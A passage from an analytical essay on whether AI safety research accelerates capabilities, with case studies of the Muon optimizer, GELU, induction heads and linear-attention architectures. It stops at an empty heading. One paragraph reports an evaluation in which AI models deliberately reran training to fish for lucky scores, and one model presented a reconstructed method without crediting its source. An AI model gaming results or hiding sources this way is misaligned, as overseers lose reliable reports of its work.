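It is tempting to conclude that if compute is the bottleneck, a group with no compute is harmless. Whitfill and Wu's second model shows why this doesn't follow for training science. They define the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run as

E = x · (research compute / training compute)

where x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If an experiment at full scale is the only one anybody trusts, x is 1. If researchers can learn the same thing from a run a thousand times smaller, x is 1,000.

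A method that makes all training twice as efficient doesn't change E. It doubles what a lab can do with both its research compute and its training compute, and the lab uses the savings to build a bigger model, which makes each near-frontier experiment bigger too. A better understanding of how small runs predict large ones does raise E, because it raises x. Providing that understanding is much of the purpose of training science. For example, a scaling law that holds over another factor of ten lets a lab replace each large experiment with ten that each use a tenth of the compute.

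The more tightly compute limits the labs, the less they gain from an ordinary new idea and the more they gain from a finding that makes small experiments trustworthy. The argument that training science adds little to capabilities because compute is scarce therefore relies on a premise that makes the field's most characteristic results more valuable to the labs. Whitfill and Wu assume a constant x, so their data can't be used to estimate how much such a finding would add. Gundlach's results suggest that x has limits, since some effects barely show at small scale, and Kaplan's error shows how a lab can go wrong by trusting small runs too much.

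### Sutskever's case for ideas

Ilya Sutskever thinks the main limit on AI progress has shifted from compute to ideas. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he complained that AI had more companies than ideas. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. In the 1990s, he said, people had good ideas but their computers were too small to prove them. Companies later learned that a known recipe improved reliably with more data and compute. This was a low-risk investment, so they all made it and stopped looking for alternatives. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He concluded that the field was back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

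His evidence is that the great ideas needed little hardware. Besides the transformer, he mentioned AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom and ran on two graphics processors.

This is good evidence that a small group can produce a major idea, but it includes only the successes. Researchers tried many other ideas in the same years, and the figure for the successful idea's hardware leaves out the hardware used on the failures. Patel asked how Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, would know which of fifty ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever replied that the $3 billion it had raised went further than it seemed, because rivals spend so much on serving customers and building products. Patel answered that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever said that OpenAI had to spread that money over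 many more projects.

Sutskever also has an interest in the answer, since he runs a company with less compute than its competitors. Patel first interviewed him when Sutskever was still OpenAI's chief scientist, and one chapter of that interview is called "New ideas are overrated". He may have changed his mind as the returns to scaling changed. Either way, his claim is about ideas for a new way of training models, and he granted that compute sets companies apart when they all use the same approach. His argument therefore applies less to a safety group that helps the labs understand their present approach than to one that discovers a different approach.

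### AI models as a source of ideas

If AI models could produce many good ideas, human insights would be much less valuable to the labs. Two tests published in October 2026 measured different parts of this ability and got very different results.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research institute Epoch AI tested whether models could discover a new training method on their own. For comparison, Epoch used a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Epoch gave two models that had never seen the paper on this method, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access, and asked each for a method that would beat a strong existing one. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it also slowed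 training, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after accounting for that. Fable 5's method didn't help.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Their reasoning shows that this was deliberate. Fable 5 wrote that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

Epoch then tried newer models that had probably been trained on the paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial reconstruction of the human method that it presented without mentioning the source. Fable 5.1 began to implement the method but stopped after several poor results. Neither matched the original. A published insight may therefore not be immediately useful to everyone, since these models had the idea and still couldn't get its full value. A lab's human engineers would presumably do better. The test covers only one invention, and a different one might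 have been easier to rediscover.

The other test measured how well a model runs a research project when it is given the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight tasks, such as selecting training data and training small language models. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every case, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 processor. The team also recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent, and used their best attempt at each task as the standard.

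Efficiency here means how little compute a researcher needs to reach a given score. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. Among the leading models, efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months.

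On TasteVal's tasks, thinking can also replace compute, since a researcher who chooses experiments twice as well needs half the time on the same machine. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think much longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53% more, although the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no effect. TasteVal measures this substitution more directly than anything in the economists' data, but its tasks fit on a single processor and return a clear score within minutes. Hiding the scoring rule roughly halved the models' efficiency. Whitfill and Wu found no substitute for experiments near the frontier, which are slower and harder to interpret.

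Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models invented anything. They had an AI model sort 540 solutions from 18 models into four classes: tuning a known recipe, combining known parts, modifying a part, and inventing a new one. None of the solutions counted as an invention, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. But the human experts didn't invent anything either, and 92% of their solutions tuned or combined existing methods. Perhaps no one invents things in forty hours on one machine, so the result can't show that people are better at it than models.

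Other evaluations from 2026 point the same way as Epoch's:

- Prime Intellect, a company that ran recent models as autonomous researchers without internet access, found that none produced a fundamentally new method.
- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with what human researchers went on to publish. The models could identify the directions a field was taking but struggled to turn them into concrete approaches.
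- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human and 50% for guessing.
- *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents took on the question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results.

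The labs describe AI as further along than the tests suggest. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major shifts in approach, and that humans made fewer than 10% of decisions about direction. This is compatible with the tests if the few decisions humans made matter most.

If models are good at combining and tuning known methods but poor at inventing them, they lower the value of some human findings and raise the value of others. A safety group that discovers a better setting for an optimizer saves a lab very little, because the lab's agents would have found it in a few days for a few hundred dollars. A new way of training, or a new reason to trust small experiments, is worth more than before, since agents can test and refine it at a thirtieth of the cost of an expert. Muon, a human-designed optimizer from 2024, is the kind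 of finding that would gain in value. As agents improve, a group's effect on capabilities will depend increasingly on whether it ever produces such a finding.

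## How one published finding spreads, and whether it would have been found anyway

The Muon optimizer is the best recent example of what critics of training science worry about. A handful of people published the idea, and companies with enormous budgets were using it within months. Muon came out of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, not out of safety research, but a useful finding from a safety group would have to go through the same steps to spread.

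### From publication to a frontier training run

Before a lab uses a published finding in an expensive training run, someone there has to notice it, test it on a small model, test it again at larger scale, fix what breaks, and convince colleagues to take the risk. Many ideas never reach the small-model test. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) lists 400 published versions of the activation function, a small component of neural networks, which is far more than any lab would try.

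Most new optimizers fall short of their inventors' claims when someone tests them fairly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten recent optimizers whose inventors said they trained models 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. When the team tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast. Many of the original comparisons had used a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) doubled AdamW's speed on a model with 100 million parameters, so a new optimizer could look twice as fast against those settings without being any better.

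The 2019 paper that introduced the optimizer LAMB reported that LAMB beat Adam, AdamW's predecessor, when each training step used a very large number of examples. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) reported that Adam, once properly tuned, reached a lower error than LAMB in the same kind of test.

An idea that works in a fair small-scale test can still fail at a larger scale. In Wen's experiments, the advantage of the best optimizers fell from 1.4-fold at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that one family of optimizers beat AdamW in small models but lost its lead at 720 million parameters. It also ranks Muon below two refinements of AdamW, which conflicts with Wen's results. Wen and colleagues think the results differ mainly because the other team used much less text per training step.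 A lab that read both papers would still have needed to run its own test.

The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) quotes Michael Crawshaw, a researcher, who calls the rejected optimizers a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". Keller Jordan, who led the work on Muon, blames the researchers for this. He reasons that companies spend billions of dollars on training and badly want to spend less, so a method they ignore probably doesn't halve the cost as claimed.

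### How Muon works

Most of a network's parameters sit in matrices, and at each training step the optimizer works out an update for every matrix. AdamW scales each number in the matrix separately. Muon works on the matrix as a whole. It keeps a running total, M, of recent gradients. A gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the optimizer moves the parameters the opposite way. Any matrix M equals a product UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain a set of directions and Σ contains their strengths. In a typical update, a few directions are far stronger than the rest. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal to 1 and changes the parameters W by

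W ← W − η·UVᵀ

where η is the learning rate. The network then learns along the weak directions as fast as along the strong ones. An exact calculation of U and V would be too slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with five rounds of matrix multiplication. Jordan estimated that this adds less than 1% to the computation in a typical training run.

### From a speed contest to trillion-parameter models

The contest was the NanoGPT speedrun, which began when Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released code for a small language model and challenged others to train it as efficiently as possible. A commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compared the contest to hobbyists getting better at growing a common bacterium, and thought it very unlikely to help large-scale AI. At least one result of the contest, Muon, did help.

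On 15 October 2024, Muon made the record run 1.35 times as fast. Jordan and six co-authors published a full description on 8 December. By then seven people had set twelve more records with Muon, and any of them could have switched back to AdamW if that had been faster. In the largest test by Jordan's group, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took 10 hours on eight H100 processors with Muon and 13.3 hours with AdamW. The write-up left open whether Muon would work on models with more than 20 billion parameters and whether its calculations could run efficiently on a large cluster.

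Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, took up both questions in February 2025. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more text. They had to make three additions:

- **Weight decay.** Some parameters kept growing until the computer's number format could no longer store them precisely. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter a little at each step, solved this.
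- **Scaling by shape.** The typical size of Muon's update to a matrix with A rows and B columns is 1/√max(A, B), so the largest matrices learned too slowly. Liu's team multiplied each update by 0.2·√max(A, B). This also let engineers reuse settings that they had already tuned for AdamW.
- **New software.** A cluster can divide AdamW's work anywhere, because AdamW handles each number separately, but Muon needs whole matrices. The team wrote a version that collects them, at the cost of up to 25% more communication between processors.

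With these changes, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same error, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9. The team measured this on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Its two fitted curves slowly converge as compute rises. If they hold for a frontier run of 3 × 10^24 operations, the gain there is only about 1.4. This figure is rough, because small rounding errors in the published constants change it a lot.

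The team also trained a 16-billion-parameter model called Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. Partway through training, they compared it with an otherwise identical model trained using AdamW. Moonlight scored 19.8% on a test of competition mathematics, and the AdamW model scored 16.1%. The two were almost level on a broad test of knowledge, and Moonlight did worse on one reasoning test.

Moonshot ran into another problem when it scaled up again. In a test with 53 billion parameters, values inside the attention mechanism, which controls how much each word draws on the others, climbed above 1,000. Values that large often make training unstable. The fix, called QK-Clip, checks the largest such value in each part of the mechanism and shrinks the responsible parameters whenever it exceeds 100. *Kimi K2*, which came out in July 2025, less than eight months after Jordan's write-up, describes a trillion-parameter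 model that Moonshot trained this way on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the error.

Other developers then adopted the Muon optimizer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits Muon with faster and more stable training. By September 2026 DeepSeek had modified Muon again, applying it separately to smaller pieces of some matrices. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that this worked better.

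In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA tested Muon on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Muon and a related optimizer, SOAP, both beat AdamW. They also stayed stable when each training step covered 100 million tokens, whereas AdamW got worse. Using more tokens per step lets a lab spread one training run over more processors, so measurements of compute alone may understate Muon's value to a lab with a very large cluster.

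Khona and colleagues blame the slow adoption of such optimizers on their computational cost and numerical problems. *Dion* (April 2025) warned that Moonshot's software repeated so many calculations across processors that Muon would become a bottleneck when training a model with 405 billion parameters. *EnergyCal* (October 2026) proposed a fix for the sudden jumps in error that still occurred when Muon trained certain kinds of large model.

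Small teams could benefit from all this with little work of their own. PyTorch, a standard software library for training networks, now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's and Moonshot's methods of scaling the updates. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), from a Portuguese-language project, compared Muon with AdamW on 25 billion tokens, found training steadier with Muon, and switched to it.

### What Muon was worth, and what labs keep to themselves

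Estimates of Muon's gain differ widely. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, Moonshot's estimate of a 1.9-fold gain is worth about 100 days of progress, while the 1.1-fold gain that Wen and colleagues measured at 1.2 billion parameters is worth 15. Even 15 days is far more than the few hours a year expected of a small safety group based on its headcount. Muon therefore supports the reply to Christiano on one point, that a handful of people can have a much larger effect than their number suggests. But the method as published did not work at the labs' scale. Moonshot had to find out why it broke and pay for the training runs that proved the fixes.

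The public record covers only the labs that publish their methods. When Liu and colleagues compared Moonlight with similar models, they listed the optimizer for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as "Unknown", even though anyone can download the model. A lab can use what it learns from these papers without publishing anything itself. Jordan now works at OpenAI, according to the Simons Foundation, so his next idea may go unpublished.

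Secrecy also makes it hard to estimate what publication changed, because nobody outside the labs can check what they had already found. If a leading lab already had an equivalent of Muon, Jordan's write-up didn't speed up that lab, although it helped the lab's competitors catch up.

### GELU, from an author who later worked on safety

Dan Hendrycks, who later warned about capabilities externalities with Mazeika, had himself helped to invent a widely used component of neural networks. Each artificial neuron applies a simple rule, the activation function, to its input. In 2016 the usual choice was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed

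GELU(x) = x·Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a random number from the standard normal distribution is below x. The curve looks like ReLU with the corner rounded off, and it lets small negative values through in weakened form. The paper gives no safety motive. Its aim is accuracy, so it is a better example of what someone in the safety field can contribute to capabilities than of an accidental side effect.

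The measured gains were small. GELU cut the error from 8.16% to 7.89% on one standard image-recognition test and from 21.77% to 20.74% on another. In speech recognition the error fell from 29.5% to 29.3%, and in labelling parts of speech in tweets it fell from 12.67% to 12.57%. These networks were tiny by today's standards, so the results don't show how much compute GELU saves in a large language model. But GELU is very easy to try because it adds no settings to tune and an engineer can swap it in with one line of code. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) notes that GELU was used in BERT and GPT, two of the first large transformer models.

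Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a similar function, x·σ(x), where σ is another S-shaped curve. It did worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU. In 2017 researchers at Google found the same function through an automated search and published it under the name Swish. GELU reached large language models with GPT and BERT in 2018. By then their developers had a published alternative that was nearly as good, so the counterfactual effect of GELU was roughly the difference in performance between the two.

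### How rediscovery limits the acceleration

A finding speeds up AI only during the period when others would not have had it. By the earlier conversion, a gain of g is worth ln(g)/r years of progress, where r is the growth rate of effective compute (ln 10, or about 2.3, for tenfold yearly growth). If someone else would have made the same finding m years later, the finding brings a given level of capability forward by at most

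min(ln(g)/r, m)

With tenfold growth and a gain of 1.5, the first limit is 64 days. The full effect applies only to capabilities that arrive before someone would have rediscovered the finding. In the next table, the labs start using the finding on day 0 and would have started on day 180 without the publication.

| Arrival if nobody ever made the finding | Arrival with the publication | Arrival without the publication | Brought forward by |
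|---|---|---|---|
| Day 100 | Day 36 | Day 100 | 64 days |
| Day 200 | Day 136 | Day 180 | 44 days |
| Day 240 | Day 176 | Day 180 | 4 days |
| Day 300 | Day 236 | Day 236 | 0 days |

In the last row, the labs have the same method and the same compute by day 236 whether or not anyone published early. A finding that others would have matched within half a year therefore does not directly bring forward a dangerous capability that is three years away.

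Day 0 is the day the labs start using the finding, which can be long after publication. Muon took almost eight months to reach a published model at the scale of Kimi K2. A finding that takes that long cannot speed up a capability that is six months away. If the labs would have started using it six months later anyway, through someone else's work, it also cannot speed up a capability that is two years away. Its direct effect is then limited to capabilities that arrive in a window of several months in between.

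### How long rediscovery takes

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. Their list is strong evidence that discoveries often depend more on the state of a field than on one person. But it can't show what fraction of all discoveries would have been repeated. The delays could also be long. Newton worked out calculus about ten years before Leibniz did, a gap that in AI would cover the whole history of the transformer.

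Once Muon was public, different people made the same improvements to it at nearly the same time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that others were also adding weight decay to Muon and correcting the scale of its updates at the time. Two of Jordan's collaborators independently found the same way to reduce the compute needed for its central calculation. For refinements of a known method, m seems to be weeks or months.

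The original idea took much longer to develop. Researchers were already equalising the strengths of an update in 2015. In 2022 another team came very close to Muon, but it applied the running total after the equalising step instead of before, and used a slower calculation. The team reported that a well-tuned conventional optimizer beat its own, and hardly anyone noticed. The main ingredient was available to every lab for nine years, but no one is known to have made it work for language models in that time. By 2024, the theorist Jeremy Bernstein had been posting about a closely related method for months and had recommended the fast calculation that Muon uses. If Jordan had not worked on Muon that autumn, someone else, perhaps Bernstein, would probably have combined these ideas fairly soon.

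Labs could also have found a different optimizer that works about as well as Muon. In Wen's tests, SOAP and another optimizer, Kron, overtook Muon when the models trained on eight times the usual amount of text, and Khona and colleagues found a version of SOAP slightly better than Muon. SOAP needs much more memory, though, which makes it less attractive to a lab. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) shows that random or even inverted strengths work just as well as Muon's equal ones. The value of g should therefore be the gain over whatever the labs would have used instead. If Muon were 1.3 times as efficient as AdamW and the next best option 1.25 times, Muon's own gain would be 1.04, which is worth six days.

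Some people in the AI safety community doubt that anyone else would soon have done the same work, because they think the best candidate for a frontier research role is often much better than the second best. The nine years before Muon fit this view, since making the idea work took someone with unusual skill and persistence. There is also some evidence from the life sciences. The economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and found that their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and never recovered. So colleagues can't fully replace what a top scientist contributed. But a drop of that size is also compatible with most of the work going ahead anyway, and collaborators' output may be a poor guide to how long a particular discovery would have been delayed.

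AI agents should help people make some kinds of findings sooner. Prime Intellect had agents compete in a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, where they tuned and combined existing variants of Muon. People had to remind them to keep improving on each new record instead of stopping at the first target. It is much less clear whether agents like these would have found Muon itself.

### The chance that a paper matters

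Most papers on training lead to no gain, so an estimate for a typical paper has to include the chance of success. If a paper has a 1% chance of producing a gain of 1.5, its expected acceleration is 1% of 64 days, or 0.64 days (15 hours), before any reduction for rediscovery. The headcount estimate was 1.3 hours a year for 30 researchers. If those researchers published 30 such papers a year, the expected acceleration would be 19 days, about 350 times the headcount estimate.

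Nearly all of the difference from the headcount estimate comes from assuming that each paper has a 1% chance of success. Matching that estimate would require a chance of about 1 in 35,000. Nobody has measured the true figure, but the pace of the whole field gives some idea of what is plausible. Suppose better methods account for a 2.5-fold gain each year, at the low end of the published estimates, and bigger budgets account for the rest of the tenfold growth. Researchers worldwide would then produce the equivalent of about 2.3 findings a year, each with a 1.5-fold gain. If 10,000 lab researchers are responsible, that is one finding per 4,400 researcher-years. A safety researcher who published one paper a year with a 1% success rate would be 44 times as productive as a lab researcher.

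That is hard to believe of people who are mostly trying to do something else. The record of optimizers also suggests that 1% is generous. The ten on Wen's list all came from people who were trying to make training faster and thought they had succeeded, but only Muon had clearly entered large-scale use by 2025. By contrast, many papers in training science only describe what happens during training, without proposing a new method.

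Ideas also vary in value, which an average doesn't show. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen improvements to the speedrun, none of which saved more than four seconds. Together they cut the time by a fifth, making the run about 1.25 times as fast, while Muon alone had already made it 1.35 times as fast.

The largest possible findings can dominate the expected value even if they are very unlikely. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* gives the example of superposition, in which networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons. A breakthrough in understanding it might make models much easier to interpret and also make transformers ten times cheaper to train or run. At tenfold yearly growth, a tenfold gain in training efficiency is worth a year of progress. A 1-in-1,000 chance of that gain adds 0.37 days to a paper's expected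 acceleration, more than half as much as a 1% chance of a 1.5-fold gain. No one can tell in advance whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

Rediscovery reduces the effect of the biggest findings most. A 1.05-fold gain equals eight days of progress, and others would rarely find it sooner than that. A tenfold gain equals a year of progress, but if another team would have found it in four months, publishing it brings progress forward by at most four months. So how much a heavy tail of large gains strengthens the case against publishing depends on how quickly others would find the best ideas. They may find them quickly, because everyone is looking for a tenfold saving, or slowly, because hardly anyone would think of them.

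### What remains after rediscovery

The formula covers only the direct effect. An early finding can also leave a lasting lead, because other researchers start building on it sooner. Khona and colleagues list ten variants of Muon, including NorMuon and Mousse. If Muon had appeared six months later, many of them would probably have appeared later too, and this line of research might never have caught up. If such follow-up work accounts for 1% of all progress, a six-month head start brings every later system forward by about 1% of six months, or 1.8 days.

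Investment can have a similar effect. A better model brings in more customers, investors put up more money, and the company buys more processors, which it keeps after its rivals have caught up with the original finding. If a finding leaves the labs with 1% more compute than they would otherwise have had, they gain the equivalent of a day and a half of growth at a tenfold yearly rate, whether or not anyone else would have made the same finding a month later.

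This matters much more for some findings than for others. Investors look at products and revenue, and few follow research on optimizers. A method that cuts training costs by a few percent changes a lab's finances only slightly, and the lab may already be buying processors as fast as it can get them. Any extra money also takes time to turn into working data centres. But a finding that makes a new kind of product possible can change how much money flows into the whole industry.

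## What safety-motivated studies have contributed so far

Research since 2020 provides a rough check on guesses about how often safety-motivated work helps capabilities. The two most important studies are a 2020 OpenAI paper on scaling laws, which helped to justify building GPT-3, and a 2022 Anthropic paper on how language models continue repeated patterns, which designers of new kinds of language model have credited.

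### Induction heads

Suppose a story mentions "Delia Marsh" once, and much later the word "Delia" comes up again. A good language model will predict "Marsh", even if the name never appeared in its training data. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a circuit that does this. It consists of two attention heads, which are parts of the network that move information between words:

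1. A head in an early layer copies information about each word to the word after it. The network's internal record for "Marsh" then includes "Delia" as the preceding word.
2. When "Delia" appears again, a head in a later layer searches for a position with "Delia" as the preceding word. It finds "Marsh" and raises the probability of that word coming next. This is the induction head.

The same rule works for any pair of words, so the network doesn't have to memorize each pair. A network with only one layer can't form the circuit, because one head needs the other's output.

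"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is training science as well as interpretability. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In every size of model with more than one layer, they found a short period early in training, visible as a bump in the loss curve, when induction heads formed and the model became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When they altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement happened at that time too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the improvement. For large models, they acknowledged that they had only correlational evidence.

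Their stated motive was safety. They hoped that reverse-engineering networks would help people anticipate problems in stronger models. They also thought the abrupt change was worth studying because dangerous behaviour might appear just as abruptly.

### H3 and Hyena

Nine months later, a team mostly from Stanford used this work to improve the state space model, a rival to the transformer. A transformer's attention compares each word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each word. In 2022 such models needed less computation than transformers on long texts but were noticeably worse at language.

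To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, gave small networks two puzzles that they connected to the induction heads paper. In one, the network reads 30 symbols and has to repeat whichever one followed a special marker. In the other, called associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", sees "a" again, and has to answer "2". These are the accuracies in percent:

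| Network | Induction head puzzle | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D, an existing state space model | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces, another one | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3, the team's new design | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The team concluded that existing state space models lacked two abilities, storing the symbol that follows a particular event and comparing symbols at different positions. They built the H3 layer to supply both. In simplified form, its output is

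Q ⊙ D(S(K) ⊙ V)

where Q, K and V are three signals computed from the input and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. S stores the last few symbols, and D can store information for the rest of the text. When the "2" in "a 2" arrives, S still holds the "a", and multiplying by V lets the "2" through into D. When "a" comes up again, multiplying by Q releases the "2". S therefore does roughly the job of the early head in the induction circuit.

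The new layer also helped with real language. On a collection of web text, H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 and 24.9 for the older state space models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. A hybrid that kept two attention layers did better than the transformer, reaching 19.6.

Two months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3's design in *Hyena Hierarchy* and tested the new design, Hyena, on harder versions of the puzzles, which they called mechanistic interpretability benchmarks. On recall puzzles with 131,000 symbols, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%. The designs that did best on the puzzles also did best on real text, so the puzzles looked like a way to screen new ideas with little compute. At 355 million parameters, Hyena almost matched a transformer while using 18%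 less training compute. If that saving had held at larger scales, it would have equalled about a month of progress at tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. But in the next smaller pair of models, the saving was under 1%.

### What people expected in 2023

These papers alarmed some people in AI safety because they were concrete examples of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* predicted that neither H3 nor Hyena would bring advanced AI much closer, and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art, but it still described growing worry about publishing interpretability research.

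Lawrence Chan, who had written about the same question with Marius Hobbhahn, replied that researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but Chan knew of none that had persisted as models got bigger. Chan cautioned that each case is weak evidence because so few advances of any kind last, and that a single lasting one could have a very large effect. Another commenter noticed that all the papers using interpretability to improve capabilities seemed to rely on one line of work, Anthropic's research on transformer circuits.

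By the end of 2023, the sceptics looked right about H3 and Hyena. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models under the same conditions and found that transformers still performed best. On average, 82% of the gap came from predictions that required recalling pairs of words seen earlier in the text, though these made up only 6.4% of all predictions. A transformer with 70 million parameters recalled such pairs better than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

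The earlier recall puzzles were too easy. Each had a single question, always in the same place, and used fewer than 50 different symbols. Networks could get a perfect score and still fail on real text. The induction heads work had led designers to an ability that mattered, but passing the puzzles was poor evidence that a network had it. Arora and colleagues proposed a harder puzzle, multi-query associative recall (MQAR), with several questions at varying positions and a large vocabulary.

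### Linear attention in the largest open models

H3 and Hyena are now little used, but related designs are still in use. Some of the largest open models consist mostly of layers with a fixed-size memory. These layers come from two lines of research, only one of which includes H3.

Tri Dao, who worked on both H3 and Hyena, continued that line of work with Albert Gu in *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023). *Mamba* makes the updates to the summary depend on the current word, so that the network can keep some information and discard the rest. They wrote that intuition from two puzzles, one of them the induction head puzzle, had guided this change. Mamba's basic block also combines H3's design with a standard part of the transformer.

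The other line starts with DeltaNet, which Imanol Schlag and colleagues published in 2021, before the induction heads paper. Its memory is a matrix S that links keys to values, much as the recall puzzle links "a" to "2". When a new key k and value v arrive, the layer looks up the value that S currently gives for k and corrects the difference:

S ← S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ

Here β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. The rule dates from 1960. DeltaNet was too slow to train at scale until Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, found a way to process many words at once. One reason they gave for the work, citing Arora's results, was that existing alternatives to attention had poor recall.

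*Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) then combined the two lines of work. Its model, Gated DeltaNet, makes DeltaNet's corrections and also shrinks the whole memory at each step to clear out old information, as Mamba's successor, Mamba2, does. In tests of models with 1.3 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet found a number hidden in about 4,000 tokens of text 92.2% of the time, compared with 18.6% for DeltaNet and 56.2% for Mamba2.

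Moonshot, the company that first scaled up Muon, built on this work in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It gave each channel of the memory its own rate of forgetting and called the result Kimi Delta Attention. The model has three of these layers for every layer of ordinary attention. It outperformed a model trained the same way with only ordinary attention, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million-token context. Songlin Yang, who worked on both of the 2024 DeltaNet papers, also co-wrote this one.

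Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, is essentially a scaled-up version of this model, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Its November successor, K3.1 Pro, uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers. Other developers have also adopted this type of attention layer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching to it from Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen3-Next uses, raised scores on one broad knowledge test by five points.

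So the 2023 post was right about H3 and Hyena but wrong about the type of architecture, at least among open models. The connection to interpretability gets weaker at each step:

| Architecture | What connects it to induction heads | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | Its designers built it to pass the two puzzles | Strong |
| Hyena | It generalises H3, and harder puzzles guided the design | Strong |
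| Mamba | One puzzle helped to motivate it, and its block builds on H3 | Moderate |
| DeltaNet | Poor recall motivated the 2024 work, but the layer is older | Weak |
| Gated DeltaNet | It borrows from Mamba2 and also aims at better recall | Weak |
| Kimi Linear and K3 | MQAR was one of three puzzles that Moonshot used as tests | Weak |

A small component of H3 may also have survived in Kimi Linear, which includes short convolutions. These give each word some information about the few words before it, as the early head does in the induction circuit and S does in H3. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, perplexity rose from 5.65 to 5.70. They credit several recent architectures for the idea, so it is uncertain whether it came from H3.

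Chan's statement therefore needs only a small correction. The lasting contribution was a way to test designs, and researchers would probably have had one anyway. Associative recall already appeared in machine learning papers from 2014 and 2016, and Fu and colleagues credit their version to the 2016 paper. Arora's team identified the problem by sorting prediction errors on ordinary text, which doesn't require knowing about induction heads. The Anthropic paper's main contribution was probably a reason to believe that recall matters so much for language.

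Nobody has measured how much sooner these layers arrived because of the paper. If they make training 10% more efficient and the paper brought them forward by several months, its direct effect would be at most 15 days, and part of the credit would belong to everyone who developed the layers. This calculation leaves out the main reason for using the layers, which is that they process long texts more efficiently.

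### The 2020 scaling laws

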